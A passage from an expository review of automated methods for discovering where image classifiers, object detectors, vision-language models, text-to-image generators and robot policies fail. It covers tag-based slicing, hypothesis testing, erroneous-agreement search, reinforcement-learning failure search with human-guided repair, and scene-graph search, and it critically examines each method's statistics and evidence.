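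Naming the groups adds to the problem, because the procedure returns the closest phrase on its list even when none fits. Chen and colleagues cite "a photo of skiing at sandal", a description that such methods produced in earlier work, and report that similar descriptions confused people who tried to act on them.

### Tagging first, enumerating afterwards

HiBug2 instead describes every image before looking at where the errors occur, so each slice has a readable definition from the start.

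1. GPT proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. To find them, it compares pairs of images from the dataset and considers what makes the task difficult, for example which features could blur two similar classes.
2. For each attribute it draws up a fixed list of tags, such as "yes" and "no" for whether the object is damaged, and then assigns one tag per attribute to every image.
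3. A program enumerates combinations of tags and computes the model's accuracy on each.
4. It discards any combination on which the model does better than on a broader one that contains it, since the extra tag explains nothing, and ranks the rest from worst to best.

The third step could easily become unmanageable, because 20 attributes of four tags each give 72,960 combinations of three tags and about 1.24 million of four. Adding a tag to a combination can never increase the number of matching images, so once a combination has fewer than 10 images, HiBug2 can drop it and every larger combination that contains it. It cannot prune by accuracy this way, because accuracy may rise or fall when a tag is added. Pruning by image count made the search about 115 times faster than brute force for combinations of three tags and 510 times faster for four.

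Chen and colleagues tried the method on ImageNet photographs of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. It found 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another VLM. In one slice, ResNet18 had trouble distinguishing polar bears from white teddy bears that weren't holding anything.

The totals are much larger than the number of separate weaknesses. With 20 attributes, every image belongs to 1,140 combinations of three tags, so a few dozen difficult images can produce hundreds of overlapping slices. Some slices will also arise by chance. A classifier that is right 78% of the time, as ResNet18 was on a later test set, has about a 5% chance of getting five or more of ten images wrong, enough to put a ten-image slice over the 20-point margin. Retesting on new images would remove most of these chance slices.

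The extent to which different models failed on the same slices varied by task. Among four object detectors (models that find objects in an image and draw boxes around them), the worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average. For the three bear classifiers, the overlap was only 31%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the detectors' errors come from difficulties in the task itself, while the classifiers' errors depend more on the data each was trained on.

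Tagging gives readable slices, but it cannot find a pattern for which there is no tag. If nobody lists the direction an animal faces as a tag, the program will never report that the model fails on bears facing left. Clustering might at least have grouped those bears for a person to look at. Combinations of tags are also poor at expressing relations. The tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not specify whether a person or a wall hides the bicycle, which may matter a great deal for a detector.

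### Hypotheses in whole sentences

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) addresses relations by testing sentences instead of tags. The system works on single objects, because judging a whole image would mix a missed bicycle with all the cars the detector found correctly.

The sentences come from two places. A language model lists conditions that are likely to make the task hard, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. Separately, a VLM captions regions of images from the dataset, and the language model turns recurring features of those captions into further hypotheses. The next step ties each hypothesis to particular objects. The VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, looks at a marked object and answers whether the sentence is true of it. If z(yes) and z(no) are the raw scores that the VLM gives to the two answers, the match between hypothesis h and object u is

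$$c^{(h)}(u) = \frac{e^{z(\text{yes})}}{e^{z(\text{yes})} + e^{z(\text{no})}},$$

a number between 0 and 1.

The statistical test checks whether errors become more common as the match gets stronger. If partly hidden bicycles are a weakness, the detector should do worst on the bicycles that fit this description best. The program takes the objects with a match above 0.5, sorts them by match, slides a window along the list and fits a line to the errors within each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. In the published examples, the hypothesis about dumpsters that look like trucks passed the test, and the one about very distant cars did not.

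This is a lenient test, since a window may contain as few as five objects and one steep stretch is enough. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which requires a significant rank correlation between match and error. On their benchmark the two performed almost identically, with F1 scores of 0.78 for the stricter version and 0.77 for the original. (F1 combines the share of accepted slices that are real with the share of real slices that are accepted.)

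To build the benchmark, GESD, Zhang and colleagues collected the errors of four object detectors and a segmentation model, which traces the outlines of objects, on over 12,000 images. Three researchers described 42 recurring failures, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. The main measure is precision at 10, the share of the ten best-matching objects in a discovered slice that belong to the true slice.

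| Method | Precision at 5 | Precision at 10 | Precision at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| FACTS, a clustering method | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

GH-ESD also returned far fewer slices than HiBug2, 102 compared with 3,666. Of these, 74% were related to a true slice for GH-ESD and 36% for HiBug2. For someone reading the results, the difference in length probably matters more than the difference in precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled which slices were related, but it had also helped write GH-ESD's hypotheses, so the percentages may favor GH-ESD.

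Real data would be harder than GESD. The team replaced every prediction outside the 42 slices with the right answer, so the random errors that could mislead a method are largely missing. A surprising amount of the result also comes from general knowledge, as the detector's errors were mostly of a kind that a well-read outsider would have predicted. The hypotheses that the language model proposed from the task description alone reached a precision at 10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those drawn from the images and 0.73 for both together.

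On older benchmarks for biased classifiers, GH-ESD's lead depends on how hard the benchmark is. On images of birds against the wrong background, Domino and GH-ESD scored a perfect 1.00. LADDER, which uses language both to find slices and to correct them, scored 0.86. On NICO++, which links many kinds of object to misleading contexts, Domino scored between 0.24 and 0.27 and GH-ESD between 0.64 and 0.69.

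### Outputs that agree when they should not

All of these methods need labels, which a collection of prompts for an image generator doesn't have. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) finds errors without labels by looking for "erroneous agreement", where two inputs differ in meaning but lead to the same output. At least one of the outputs must then be wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which.

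Their system, MultiMon, applies the idea to CLIP's text encoder, which many image generators used at the time. If the encoder gives two prompts almost the same embedding, a generator that relies on it is unlikely to draw different pictures for them, so the search doesn't need to generate any images. MultiMon compares every pair of captions in a collection and keeps those whose CLIP embeddings are very similar but whose embeddings from a separate text model, DistilRoBERTa, have a cosine similarity below 0.7. About 617,000 captions from the photo collection MS-COCO form about 190 billion pairs, of which MultiMon kept 2.1 million as candidates.

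GPT-4 then received the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity and described the general failures in them. GPT-4 wrote 82 new pairs from each description to check it, and a pair counted as a success if its CLIP similarity exceeded 0.88. The system found 14 failures using MS-COCO and a second collection of sentences, SNLI.

| Failure | Prompts that CLIP may confuse | Successful new pairs |
|---|---|---|
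| Negation | a car stopping, not stopping | 100% |
| Quantifiers | many apples, few apples | 98.7% |
| Time | opening a present, about to open it | 96.2% |
| Swapped roles | a man teaching a woman, a woman teaching a man | 91.5% |
| Presence or absence | a sky with clouds, without clouds | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | a cat on top of a car, underneath it | 89.6% |
| Subtle differences | a slightly annoyed person, a furious one | 86.6% |
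| Numbers | juggling three balls, five balls | 72.0% |
| Near-synonyms | words with similar but distinct meanings | 65.9% |
| Intensity | light rain, a heavy downpour | 62.5% |
| Identity of the subject | a man, a woman | 62.2% |
| Actions and states | a car driving, a parked car | 41.5% |
| Attributes | differences in colour or size | 35.3% |
| Homonyms | words with several meanings | 1.2% |

For 11 of the 14 descriptions, at least half of the pairs succeeded. Homonyms had a low success rate, but the rate depends on who writes the pairs. When Claude wrote them from the same description, 51.1% succeeded.

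Most of these weaknesses came from the example pairs, not from GPT-4's training. When Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 for failures without supplying any pairs, it listed only two of the 14, subtle differences and homonyms, and just 29.3% of the new pairs succeeded on average.

Two prompts with very similar embeddings do not always lead to a wrong image. To measure how often they do, Tong and colleagues took 100 of MultiMon's pairs and 100 from a baseline that started from random captions, and generated images with Midjourney or one of three versions of Stable Diffusion. Two of the researchers labelled the images without knowing which system a pair came from. At least one image was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20.5% for the baseline. These rates probably overstate how often a single prompt fails, because one wrong image was enough to fail a pair and the annotators had to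 match images to prompts that were sometimes nearly interchangeable. They judged about 9% of MultiMon's prompts to describe identical pictures.

The failures also seemed to carry over to generators that do not use CLIP. DeepFloyd, which encodes prompts with the language model T5, failed on 70.8% of the inputs tested, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, whose encoder is not public, failed on 69.3%. However, the test used only 27 inputs, all of them examples of failure from the figures in the paper's first version. A fairer test would have drawn new pairs from the 14 descriptions. Running the whole search on T5 instead of CLIP revealed eight failures, including confusion between times of day such as sunrise and midnight.

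MultiMon can also focus on one application. When told to stick to self-driving, GPT-4 wrote pairs such as a vehicle approaching a stop sign and a vehicle ignoring one. About 75% of these pairs succeeded.

The encoder may not be the whole explanation. Negation was the most reliable of the 14 failures, yet an encoder trained to handle it barely helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 in Elfatairy and colleagues' test. Tong and colleagues had warned that a better encoder would not be enough, because the generators built on the old one would have to learn to use it.

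### Image pairs that CLIP cannot tell apart

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applies the same reasoning to pictures. The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs whose similarity was above 0.95 according to CLIP but below 0.6 according to DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They looked at each pair, identified what CLIP had missed, and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images.

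People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, and of the VLMs tested, only GPT-4V and Google's Gemini did better. Even GPT-4V scored more than 50 points below people. A score below chance fits the diagnosis well, because a model that cannot tell two images apart will give the same answer to both and get every pair wrong.

GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, viewpoint and the presence of a particular feature. The researchers tested ten CLIP-type models on 15 pairs per pattern. OpenAI's original CLIP got 19.3% right. The best model, with about twice as many parameters, got 39.3%, but a model with five billion parameters, five times as many as the best, got only 33.3%. Larger models and more training data helped with colour and the state of objects, but no model got more than 26.7% right on orientation.

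Two open VLMs that use CLIP as their vision encoder, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This suggests that the encoder contributes to their failures, but there were only nine patterns, and the image pairs were chosen because they were hard for CLIP. An experiment with LLaVA gives better evidence that the encoder is a cause. Mixing DINOv2's features into LLaVA's visual input helped it answer more of the MMVP questions correctly, though it became worse at following instructions.

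These scores are for models from late 2023, and VLMs have improved a great deal since then. The models that Santelmo and colleagues tested in 2026 still had trouble with counting, one of the nine patterns, but the questions were different, so the two results cannot be compared to measure progress on MMVP.

MMVP implies that the clustering methods can miss some failures, because they use CLIP to organise the errors of other models. If CLIP places a dog facing left and a dog facing right at nearly the same point, no cluster or boundary in that space can separate them, however often the target model fails on one and not the other. Erroneous agreement similarly misses any pair that the reference encoder also confuses. MultiMon's strict limit on DistilRoBERTa similarity also discards many pairs that differ in meaning.

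### Failures that the data do not contain

All these searches can only find failures on inputs that somebody has already collected, and a better encoder would not change that. MultiMon found the confusion about time only in MS-COCO and the confusion about numbers only in SNLI. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether their detectors fail on cars almost hidden by trees, because the dataset had too few such cars.

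The problem is worst for combinations. Suppose one street photograph in 50 shows fog and one in 40 shows a barrier. If the two are independent, they appear together in one photograph in 2,000, so a dataset of 5,000 will contain two or three. HiBug2 ignores slices with fewer than 10 images, and reaching 10 would take about 20,000 photographs. The model could fail on every photograph of a barrier in fog without any of these methods reporting it. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs can give a false sense of security for reasons like this.

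HiBug2 also tries to predict error slices beyond those found in the existing data. It swaps one tag in a known error slice for a similar tag, or has GPT guess slices from the list of attributes alone. The models did worse on the predicted slices than their average, by 7.6 to 64.6% depending on the task and method. A predicted slice remains unconfirmed until someone finds or makes images to test it.

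## Reinforcement learning over named concepts, with a person choosing what to fix

If a dataset has too few photographs of barriers in fog, a program can make test inputs by altering the photographs it has. Sagar and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2024. It uses reinforcement learning to search for changes that make the target model fail, then summarises the results in a map. A person picks the failures that matter, and the team tries to remove them by fine-tuning the model.

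The experiments covered image classifiers, text summarisers and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4. These models are all old now. AlexNet, the weakest classifier, dates from 2012, and Stable Diffusion v1-4 dates from 2022. The method is more interesting than the models because it covers the whole loop from search to repair, and because its experiments show how easily a search for failures can look more successful than it is.

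### How the search works

The team counts an output as a failure if its score differs by more than the margin ε from the score of the output people specified. For a classifier, the specified output is the dataset's label. An image generator has no such label, so either a person rates the picture or a similarity score replaces that rating.

The search is a series of short trials. Each trial starts from a state s, an image or a prompt that the program draws at random from a fixed collection. The program then takes an action a that changes the concepts, for example by darkening the photograph or writing "artist" into a gap in the prompt. The target model processes the changed input s′, and the program receives a reward r.

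To choose well, the program has to learn which actions pay off in which states. Sagar and colleagues use a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method from 2015. Its central quantity, Q*(s, a), is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A table of Q-values would need a row for every possible image, so a neural network estimates the Q-values instead. It trains on random samples of earlier trials, which keeps a run of similar images from dominating what it learns. Every action is random at first, and the share of random actions then falls, but only to 60%, so the program keeps exploring throughout training.

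### Jumps and small steps

In macroscopic exploration, the program can jump to any combination of concept values in one action. For the classifiers, the concepts were rotation, darkness and saturation, which the team varied in fixed increments to get 125 combinations. The update for this mode leaves out the discounted reward from later steps, so the value of each jump depends only on its immediate reward. This makes it a bandit problem, which much simpler methods than a DQN can solve.

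The classifiers' reward depends on how confident the wrong answer was. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to its own answer, K a scaling constant and c a small number that prevents division by zero, then

$$R_{\text{macro}} = \begin{cases} K \ln\dfrac{p}{1-p+c} & \text{if the answer is wrong,}\\[2mm] -1 & \text{if it is right.}\end{cases}$$

The logarithm is positive only when p is above about one half. With K = 10, for example, the program earns about 22 points when the classifier is wrong with 90% confidence, loses about 8.5 when the classifier is wrong with 30% confidence, and loses only 1 when the classifier is right. The program therefore learns to avoid inputs on which the classifier is wrong but unsure, even though those are also failures under the definition.

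Microscopic exploration starts from a known point and changes the concepts in small, fixed steps. An engineer might use it to look more closely at a region that the jumps have flagged. Here the later rewards do count, and each step costs something:

$$R_{\text{micro}} = R_{\text{macro}} - \alpha \times \text{steps}.$$

Sagar and colleagues settled on α = 5, so a failure worth 20 points yields 15 if it takes one step and −5 if it takes five. The program therefore looks for a short path to failure. When it starts from the unaltered image, the length of the path indicates how much change the classifier tolerates. In their tests, the program relied mostly on darkness and used little rotation or saturation.

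Small steps alone would miss some failures. Sagar and colleagues trained AlexNet on images with tiny pixel changes designed to fool it, a common defence against deliberate attacks. AlexNet then did better on images close to the original but still failed at a combination of rotation, darkness and saturation far from the original.

### Stable Diffusion and 27 combinations of words

For the image generator, the concepts were words in a prompt. The program chose one of three attributes (unique, distinctive or cool), one of three professions (scientist, artist or professor) and one of three places (corporate office, research centre or classroom). It then put them into one of 21 sentences, each about a different activity, such as brainstorming new ideas or building a robot. The 27 combinations and 21 sentences give 567 prompts. Some are odd, such as a cool professor exploring a historic site in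 a classroom, so a strange picture may be caused by the prompt rather than the generator.

Small steps make no sense here, because "distinctive" does not lie halfway between "unique" and "cool". The program therefore only jumped.

Sagar and colleagues tried two rewards. The first came from people, who gave 1,000 ratings over 100 training episodes. They rated each picture's bias and its quality on scales up to 10, and the reward was the average of

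$$\text{bias} \times \text{quality}.$$

Multiplying the two ratings does not fit the stated aim of finding the word combinations with the worst image quality and the most bias. If 10 means the best quality, a biased picture (8) that looks good (9) earns 72 points, while an equally biased picture that looks terrible (2) earns 16. A botched picture without any bias earns nothing. The program therefore learns to search for attractive pictures with a strong bias and to avoid ugly ones. Invalid pictures, such as completely black ones, get a rating of −1, but a picture rated −1 on both scales would earn +1.

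Rating bias one picture at a time is also difficult. A gender imbalance appears only across many pictures, so the raters could at best judge whether each picture looked stereotyped.

The second reward used CLIP instead of human feedback. It was 100 × (1 − cosine similarity) between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the picture, so a worse match received a higher reward. The program learned similar policies from both rewards, and Sagar and colleagues conclude that CLIP is an effective substitute for human feedback. This would be surprising, since a mismatch score is not designed to measure gender bias, and men and women both match the word "scientist".

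Their evidence that the two distributions of rewards match closely is a Wasserstein distance of 0.0011 between them. (The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement that turns one distribution into another.) However, they also report a distance of 0.00134 between Stable Diffusion's failures before and after fine-tuning, and they present that as a shift. If they computed both distances in the same way, people and CLIP differed almost as much as the original and fine-tuned models did.

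### What the person sees and chooses

After the search, the program turns the Q-values for each state into probabilities:

$$P(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a_i)}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,a_j)}}.$$

It averages them over the states and plots the results as points in three dimensions. For Stable Diffusion the axes are attribute, profession and place, so each of the 27 combinations has its own point. Yellow points mark combinations that the program expects to cause failures, and large points mark combinations whose results varied little. The user can click on a point to see examples. If there are too many concepts to plot, the method computes a Wasserstein barycentre, an average position for the failures in a region, so that the user can look at one slice of the space at a time.

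The user then picks which failures to repair, in practice one to four. This requires no technical knowledge beyond reading the map and looking at the examples.

The map's probabilities always add up to 1, so they show where the target model fails more than elsewhere but not how often it fails, a weakness that a user could easily overlook. Adding 50 to every Q-value would leave the map unchanged. A generator that rarely fails could therefore have the same map as one that fails on nearly every prompt, and the user has to rely on the examples to tell them apart.

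The size of the points can also mislead, because it depends on how much the results varied. A combination the program tested only a few times can look certain if those results happened to agree. A combination it never tested should count as unknown, and Sagar and colleagues treat unvisited regions as a separate category.

### The repair and what it achieved

The failure with the highest probability was a distinct artist in a research centre. To repair it, Sagar and colleagues made new training pictures with DALL-E 3, a stronger image generator from OpenAI, adding male and female terms to the prompts to get equal numbers of men and women. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on these pictures with LoRA for four epochs.

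Before the repair, Stable Diffusion generated 1.65 men for every woman on the prompts of interest. Afterwards it generated 1.16, so the share of men among pictures with a recognisable gender fell from about 62% to about 54%. Pictures in which a person could not tell the subject's gender, for instance because of poor quality, became 43% less common.

These results point in the right direction, but the paper's text does not give the number of pictures behind them. A change from 62% to 54% would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only with at least about 250 pictures with a recognisable gender before the repair and as many after it. The two improvements may also overlap, because if many of the unclear figures had been women, sharper pictures would have moved the measured ratio towards equality even if the model drew men and women in the same proportions as before.

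It is also unclear how much the search contributed. Balanced pictures from a better generator might have helped whichever of the 27 combinations they showed, and the experiment did not test repairing a randomly chosen one. The method chose which combination the new pictures would show by how badly pictures matched their prompts according to CLIP, so the choice may have had nothing to do with gender bias.

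After the repair, the map's new peak is a distinct scientist in a corporate office. A relative map always has a peak, so this one could appear even if pictures of scientists stayed the same while pictures of artists improved. To find out whether a repair has moved a failure to another combination, a tester needs each combination's failure rate before and after the repair, which the map does not provide.

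The team retrained only the last layer of each classifier, to avoid changing the rest of its behaviour, and the results were mixed. For EfficientNetV2, the most accurate classifier, the chosen failure became less common and the new peaks were lower than the old one. For AlexNet, the search collected more reward after the repair than before. Sagar and colleagues explain that AlexNet fails in so many places that fixing one makes little difference. The text summarisers, BART and T5, also had new peaks after fine-tuning. BART's peak moved from texts with a randomly deleted word to texts with a randomly repeated one.

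If fine-tuning creates a new peak that the user dislikes, the team proposes that the user select it and fine-tune again. The published results do not show that this process converges.

### Does the DQN find more failures?

Sagar and colleagues compared the DQN with five simpler searches. One picked inputs at random. Three "greedy" searches raised the probability of returning to an input after finding a failure on it, each by a different amount. The fifth, called "threshold", kept testing one input until it recorded five successes in a row. The DQN appears to outperform all five by a wide margin.

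| Target model | Failures, simpler searches | Failures, DQN | Entropy, simpler searches | Entropy, DQN | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 33–44 | 499 | 6.91–6.94 | 5.69 | 6.97 |
| ResNet50 | 18–22 | 153 | 6.79–6.86 | 5.88 | 6.97 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 11–22 | 109 | 6.79–6.89 | 5.99 | 6.97 |
| Stable Diffusion v1-4 | 18–31 | 85 | 4.25–4.32 | 3.65 | 4.75 |

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. If a share pᵢ falls on combination i, the entropy is

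$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

and 2 to the power of H is the number of combinations that would give the same entropy if all had equal shares. On AlexNet this number is about 52 of 125 for the DQN and about 121 for the simpler searches.

The simpler searches had an unusual handicap because they chose which input to test (a class of photograph or one of the 21 sentences) but not how to alter it. If a greedy search found that goldfish in the dark caused failures, it would test goldfish again without favoring darkness. The searches' entropies are consistent with this, since they were close to the maximum for the classifiers. The comparison therefore shows that it helps to learn which combinations of concepts cause failures, but not that a DQN is a good way to learn this.

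The failure counts are also hard to interpret. AlexNet gets about 43% of ordinary test images wrong, so a random search of 1,000 images should find over 400 errors even without darkening or rotating anything, but the paper reports 33. A shorter run wouldn't explain this, because an entropy of 6.92 requires at least 121 tests, on which AlexNet would make about 52 errors. The paper does not explain how it counts failures. The figure may cover only the combination with the most failures, which would fit these numbers, and the team's next paper labels a similar row "max count".

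On that reading, the 499 failures on AlexNet are one weakness the program found about 500 times. Even if the figure is a total, a high count mainly rewards exploiting a weakness the search has already found.

The paper nevertheless treats low entropy as an advantage because it takes a sharper peak to mean the DQN is "more certain about the discovery", but a sharper peak could equally mean the DQN stopped exploring too early.

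The most serious objection is that a clever search was unnecessary because every combination could be tested. Random search took 1,470 seconds to generate 1,000 pictures, or about 1.5 seconds each. At this rate, generating one picture for each of the 567 prompts takes 14 minutes, and generating ten for each takes less than two and a half hours. With ten per prompt, the tester would have 210 pictures from which to calculate a failure rate for each combination, including the good ones. The 125 settings for the classifiers are even easier to test in full. For AlexNet, 1,000 steps took the DQN 19.3 seconds and random search 10.3 seconds, so random search could have run nearly twice as many tests in the same time.

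Reinforcement learning should be useful when there are too many combinations to test. Sagar and colleagues tried the DQN on up to 15,625 actions and found that computing time grew more slowly than exponentially, but they didn't test whether the DQN still found the worst failures. At AlexNet's speed, a program without learning could try all 15,625 actions once in less than three minutes.

They also compared reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. In their example, Bayesian optimisation got stuck near one failure while reinforcement learning explored more widely. The example does not settle which method is better, because they used a basic version of Bayesian optimisation and acknowledge that it can be adapted to separate regions and discrete actions.

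### How sparse the human feedback was

The figure of "one to four" answers includes only the choices at the end, not the 1,000 ratings used as the reward during the search. The team recruited 50 people to provide those ratings.

A thousand ratings is a small number for this field but a large one for a space of this size, averaging 37 per combination, or nearly two for each of the 567 prompts. Spread evenly, they would have been enough to estimate the average rating of every combination directly, without reinforcement learning.

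With CLIP as the reward, no ratings are needed and the person gives only a few answers, but nobody has judged whether the pictures are biased. A user who picks a point on the map will see some examples of it, but will never see a biased combination that CLIP scored as a good match.

Neither figure includes the work people did to choose the concepts, write the sentences and direct the production of the new training pictures. Sagar and colleagues accept that somebody has to narrow down the concepts, and they compare this person to a financial auditor who knows where to look for irregularities. An auditor who suspects gender bias, for example, will include professions in the search, knowing that many have a gender imbalance. The search is good at showing which of the suspected concepts cause the most trouble, but it cannot find a concept that nobody included.

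### Prompts and scores from GPT-4o

The first follow-up, *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024), deals with some of these problems by using OpenAI's GPT-4o to replace more of the human work. GPT-4o wrote the sentences, which contained 1,310 different words, compared with 61 in the original 21 sentences. It also supplied the reward by comparing the picture with the prompt and scoring how inaccurate the picture was. The map now shows the average of these rewards instead of relative probabilities, so a user can tell a model that fails a little from one that fails a lot. However, the paper does not check GPT-4o's scores against human ratings, and a score for inaccuracy is no better suited to gender bias than CLIP's.

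To reduce the number of combinations, the team added a screening stage that tests the combinations on randomly sampled prompts, adds each reward to the totals of all the words involved, and drops the words with below-average totals. But a word that causes failures only together with one other word may have a low total and be dropped, even though such interactions are a main reason for testing combinations. The screening also goes through every combination of words, so it already yields most of the information a search could provide.

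The follow-up compares the DQN with two other algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). A DQN normally picks the action with the highest estimated value. PPO and A2C instead learn a probability for each action and sample actions from those probabilities, which makes them less likely to settle on a single action.

| | DQN | PPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest count for one combination | 812 | 26 | 47 |
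| Total reward | 362,130 | 444,624 | 437,238 |
| Entropy | 1.67 | 5.95 | 5.60 |

Sagar and colleagues conclude that the DQN is suitable for finding one failure quickly, and PPO and A2C for finding many different ones. They concede that the DQN's preference for actions that have already been rewarded can limit exploration. The first paper treated the DQN's low entropy as an advantage, but it is now a reason to use a different algorithm.

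A less favorable conclusion about all three seems to fit the numbers better. The paper's appendix lists 64 combinations before the screening and 900 after it. These figures must be swapped, because screening can only remove words. If the search used 64 combinations, the highest possible entropy is 6. Making 1,000 completely random choices among them would give an entropy of about 5.95 and a highest count in the mid-twenties. PPO's results match these, so it seems to have learned little or nothing about which combinations fail.

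PPO nevertheless collected 23% more reward than the DQN. If both ran for the same number of steps, the combination that the DQN chose 812 times must have been less prone to failure than the average one. Each of the three algorithms also identified a different combination as the worst. The table does not include a random search, which would have been the obvious comparison.

For the repair, the follow-up repeats the first paper's figures, so it does not provide independent confirmation of them.

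### From pictures to robots

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to programs that control robot arms. It varies conditions such as the colour of the table, the size of the object and the lighting. Limiting the number of tests matters more here than in image generation, where each picture takes only a second or two. A robot's attempt to grasp an object takes longer and can damage the robot.

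The main change is that most of the search happens without the robot.

1. The team records a limited number of attempts under different conditions and labels each a success or a failure.
2. A network turns the camera image and a short description into an embedding of 512 numbers. Training pulls attempts with the same outcome together and pushes attempts with different outcomes apart.
3. PPO moves through this space. At each step, the program looks up the nearest recorded attempt and takes over its outcome, so no robot has to move.
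4. The trained policy ranks conditions by how likely they are to cause a failure, including conditions that nobody has recorded.

The reward for a failure is

$$\frac{K}{d+1} - 5n,$$

where K is a constant, d a penalty that grows with the distance from the recorded attempts, and n the number of times the program has just repeated the same action. The second term discourages the narrow search that the DQN had shown. It is a simple relative of the diversity rewards that other methods use to make a program look for new kinds of failure.

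To test the ranking, the team showed the system 500 pairs of attempts, each with one success and one failure. On average across three tasks, PPO ranked 80.7% of the pairs correctly, A2C 75.0% and soft actor-critic 52.2%. The best VLM, GPT-4o with five examples, reached 54.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The VLMs dated from 2024, and newer ones might do better. On 21 conditions not seen in training, the system's accuracy was between 61% and 80%, depending on the task. In a much smaller test with a real robot arm, the system correctly ranked four objects, only one of which was new to it.

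Because each virtual step copies the outcome of the nearest recorded attempt, the program predicts failures instead of observing them. It can predict that a black table is risky if attempts with similarly coloured tables have failed. But it would miss a failure unlike any on record, and the distance penalty steers the search away from regions where such failures might be. The testers also chose the conditions for the recorded attempts based on common weaknesses they already knew about, so the search still depends on what people suspect.

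This study includes the comparison that was missing for Stable Diffusion. The team fine-tuned a cube-lifting program on different selections of failures.

| Training data | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original program) | – | 67.91% |
| Failures that RoboMD ranked highest | 1.29 GB | 92.83% |
| Three failures | 1.29 GB | 75.41% |
| Five failures | 2.15 GB | 81.25% |
| Six failures | 2.58 GB | 64.76% |
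| All failures | 9.00 GB | 85.48% |

With the same amount of data, repairs based on the failures RoboMD selected did 17 points better than repairs based on three other failures, and also better than repairs based on all the failures together. This is the best evidence in the series that knowing where a model fails makes the repair more efficient. However, accuracy fell by more than 16 points between the runs with five and six failures, to below that of the original program. When results vary this much, a 17-point difference isn't convincing without several runs per selection. The space was also small again, with 21 variations for the cube task. The team applied these one at a time, so it did not look for failures that arise only from combinations.

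Sagar's publication list includes another method, from 2025, that is relevant to the fixed list of concepts. It uses reinforcement learning to generate concepts that people might not think of themselves, but it does so to explain what a classifier has learned rather than to find the classifier's failures.

### Using the structure of the concepts

A standard DQN has a separate output for each action. If it learns that "a distinctive artist in a research centre" causes failures, it does not automatically raise its estimate for "a unique artist in a research centre", although the two share most of their words. *FailureAtlas* (2025) describes a method that uses such overlaps to search for failures in text-to-image models without reinforcement learning.

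It arranges the prompts as a tree. Prompts near the root name an object with few attributes, and each branch adds another. If the generator fails on a prompt, the search skips the longer prompts below it, on the assumption that more attributes usually make the task harder. Skipping a longer prompt that would have worked loses little, because the aim is to find the smallest set of concepts that the generator cannot handle. A small predictor also estimates the success rate of untested prompts from the text embeddings of their objects and attributes. It learns from each result, and the search next tests the prompts with the lowest estimated success rates. For example, a generator that fails to draw an object in one kind of large motion often fails on other large motions of the same object.

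Starting with short prompts also makes it easier to identify the cause of a failure. Every prompt in the original Stable Diffusion experiment contained an attribute, a profession and a place, so the peak at "a distinct artist in a research centre" does not show whether the generator would have drawn an artist better without the research centre.

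## Searching combinations of concepts in simulated scenes

*FailureAtlas* stops adding attributes to a prompt once the image generator fails on it. REVELIO, which Chaudhary and colleagues used to test VLMs as drivers, instead adds more concepts to a combination when the VLM fails on it, then tests again. It uses 1,000 queries to search about a billion possible combinations for those on which the VLM fails almost every time.

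### From a scene graph to a failure rate

REVELIO describes a picture as a scene graph. Each object is a node, each relation between two objects is an edge, and both can have attributes such as distance or material. A concept is a small piece of such a graph. For example, "cyclist" is a cyclist node joined to the test car by an "in front" edge. A modifier changes an attribute of the scene, such as the weather, or moves an object from near (2 to 4 metres ahead) to far (15 to 25 metres), without adding any objects.

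Testing a set of concepts takes five steps.

1. A program joins the pieces into one graph and applies the modifiers.
2. Rules reject impossible sets, such as "far" without an object to apply to.
3. The driving simulator CARLA renders m random scenes that contain this graph, with the remaining details left to chance.
4. For each scene, the VLM chooses between an emergency stop, slowing down and continuing. The prompt states that the car is moving at 15 mph and that everything else is standing still.
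5. A second set of rules gives the right action, and the share of wrong choices is the estimate of f(C).

The rules for the right action are ranked, so an obstacle in the lane takes priority over a green light. The team checked the rules by simulating 200 scenes. Continuing towards an obstacle always ended in a collision, and so did braking at half strength for an obstacle 2 to 4 metres away. However, an emergency stop on a clear road also counts as an error, even though it doesn't damage the simulated car. A failure rate of 100% can therefore mean that the car always crashes or that it is always too cautious.

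The second test domain was a household robot that must notice dangers such as broken glass near a child. This domain had 33 concepts instead of 30, and an image generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, created the scenes from written descriptions. Unlike a simulator, an image generator may leave out something in the description.

### Building up sets with beam search

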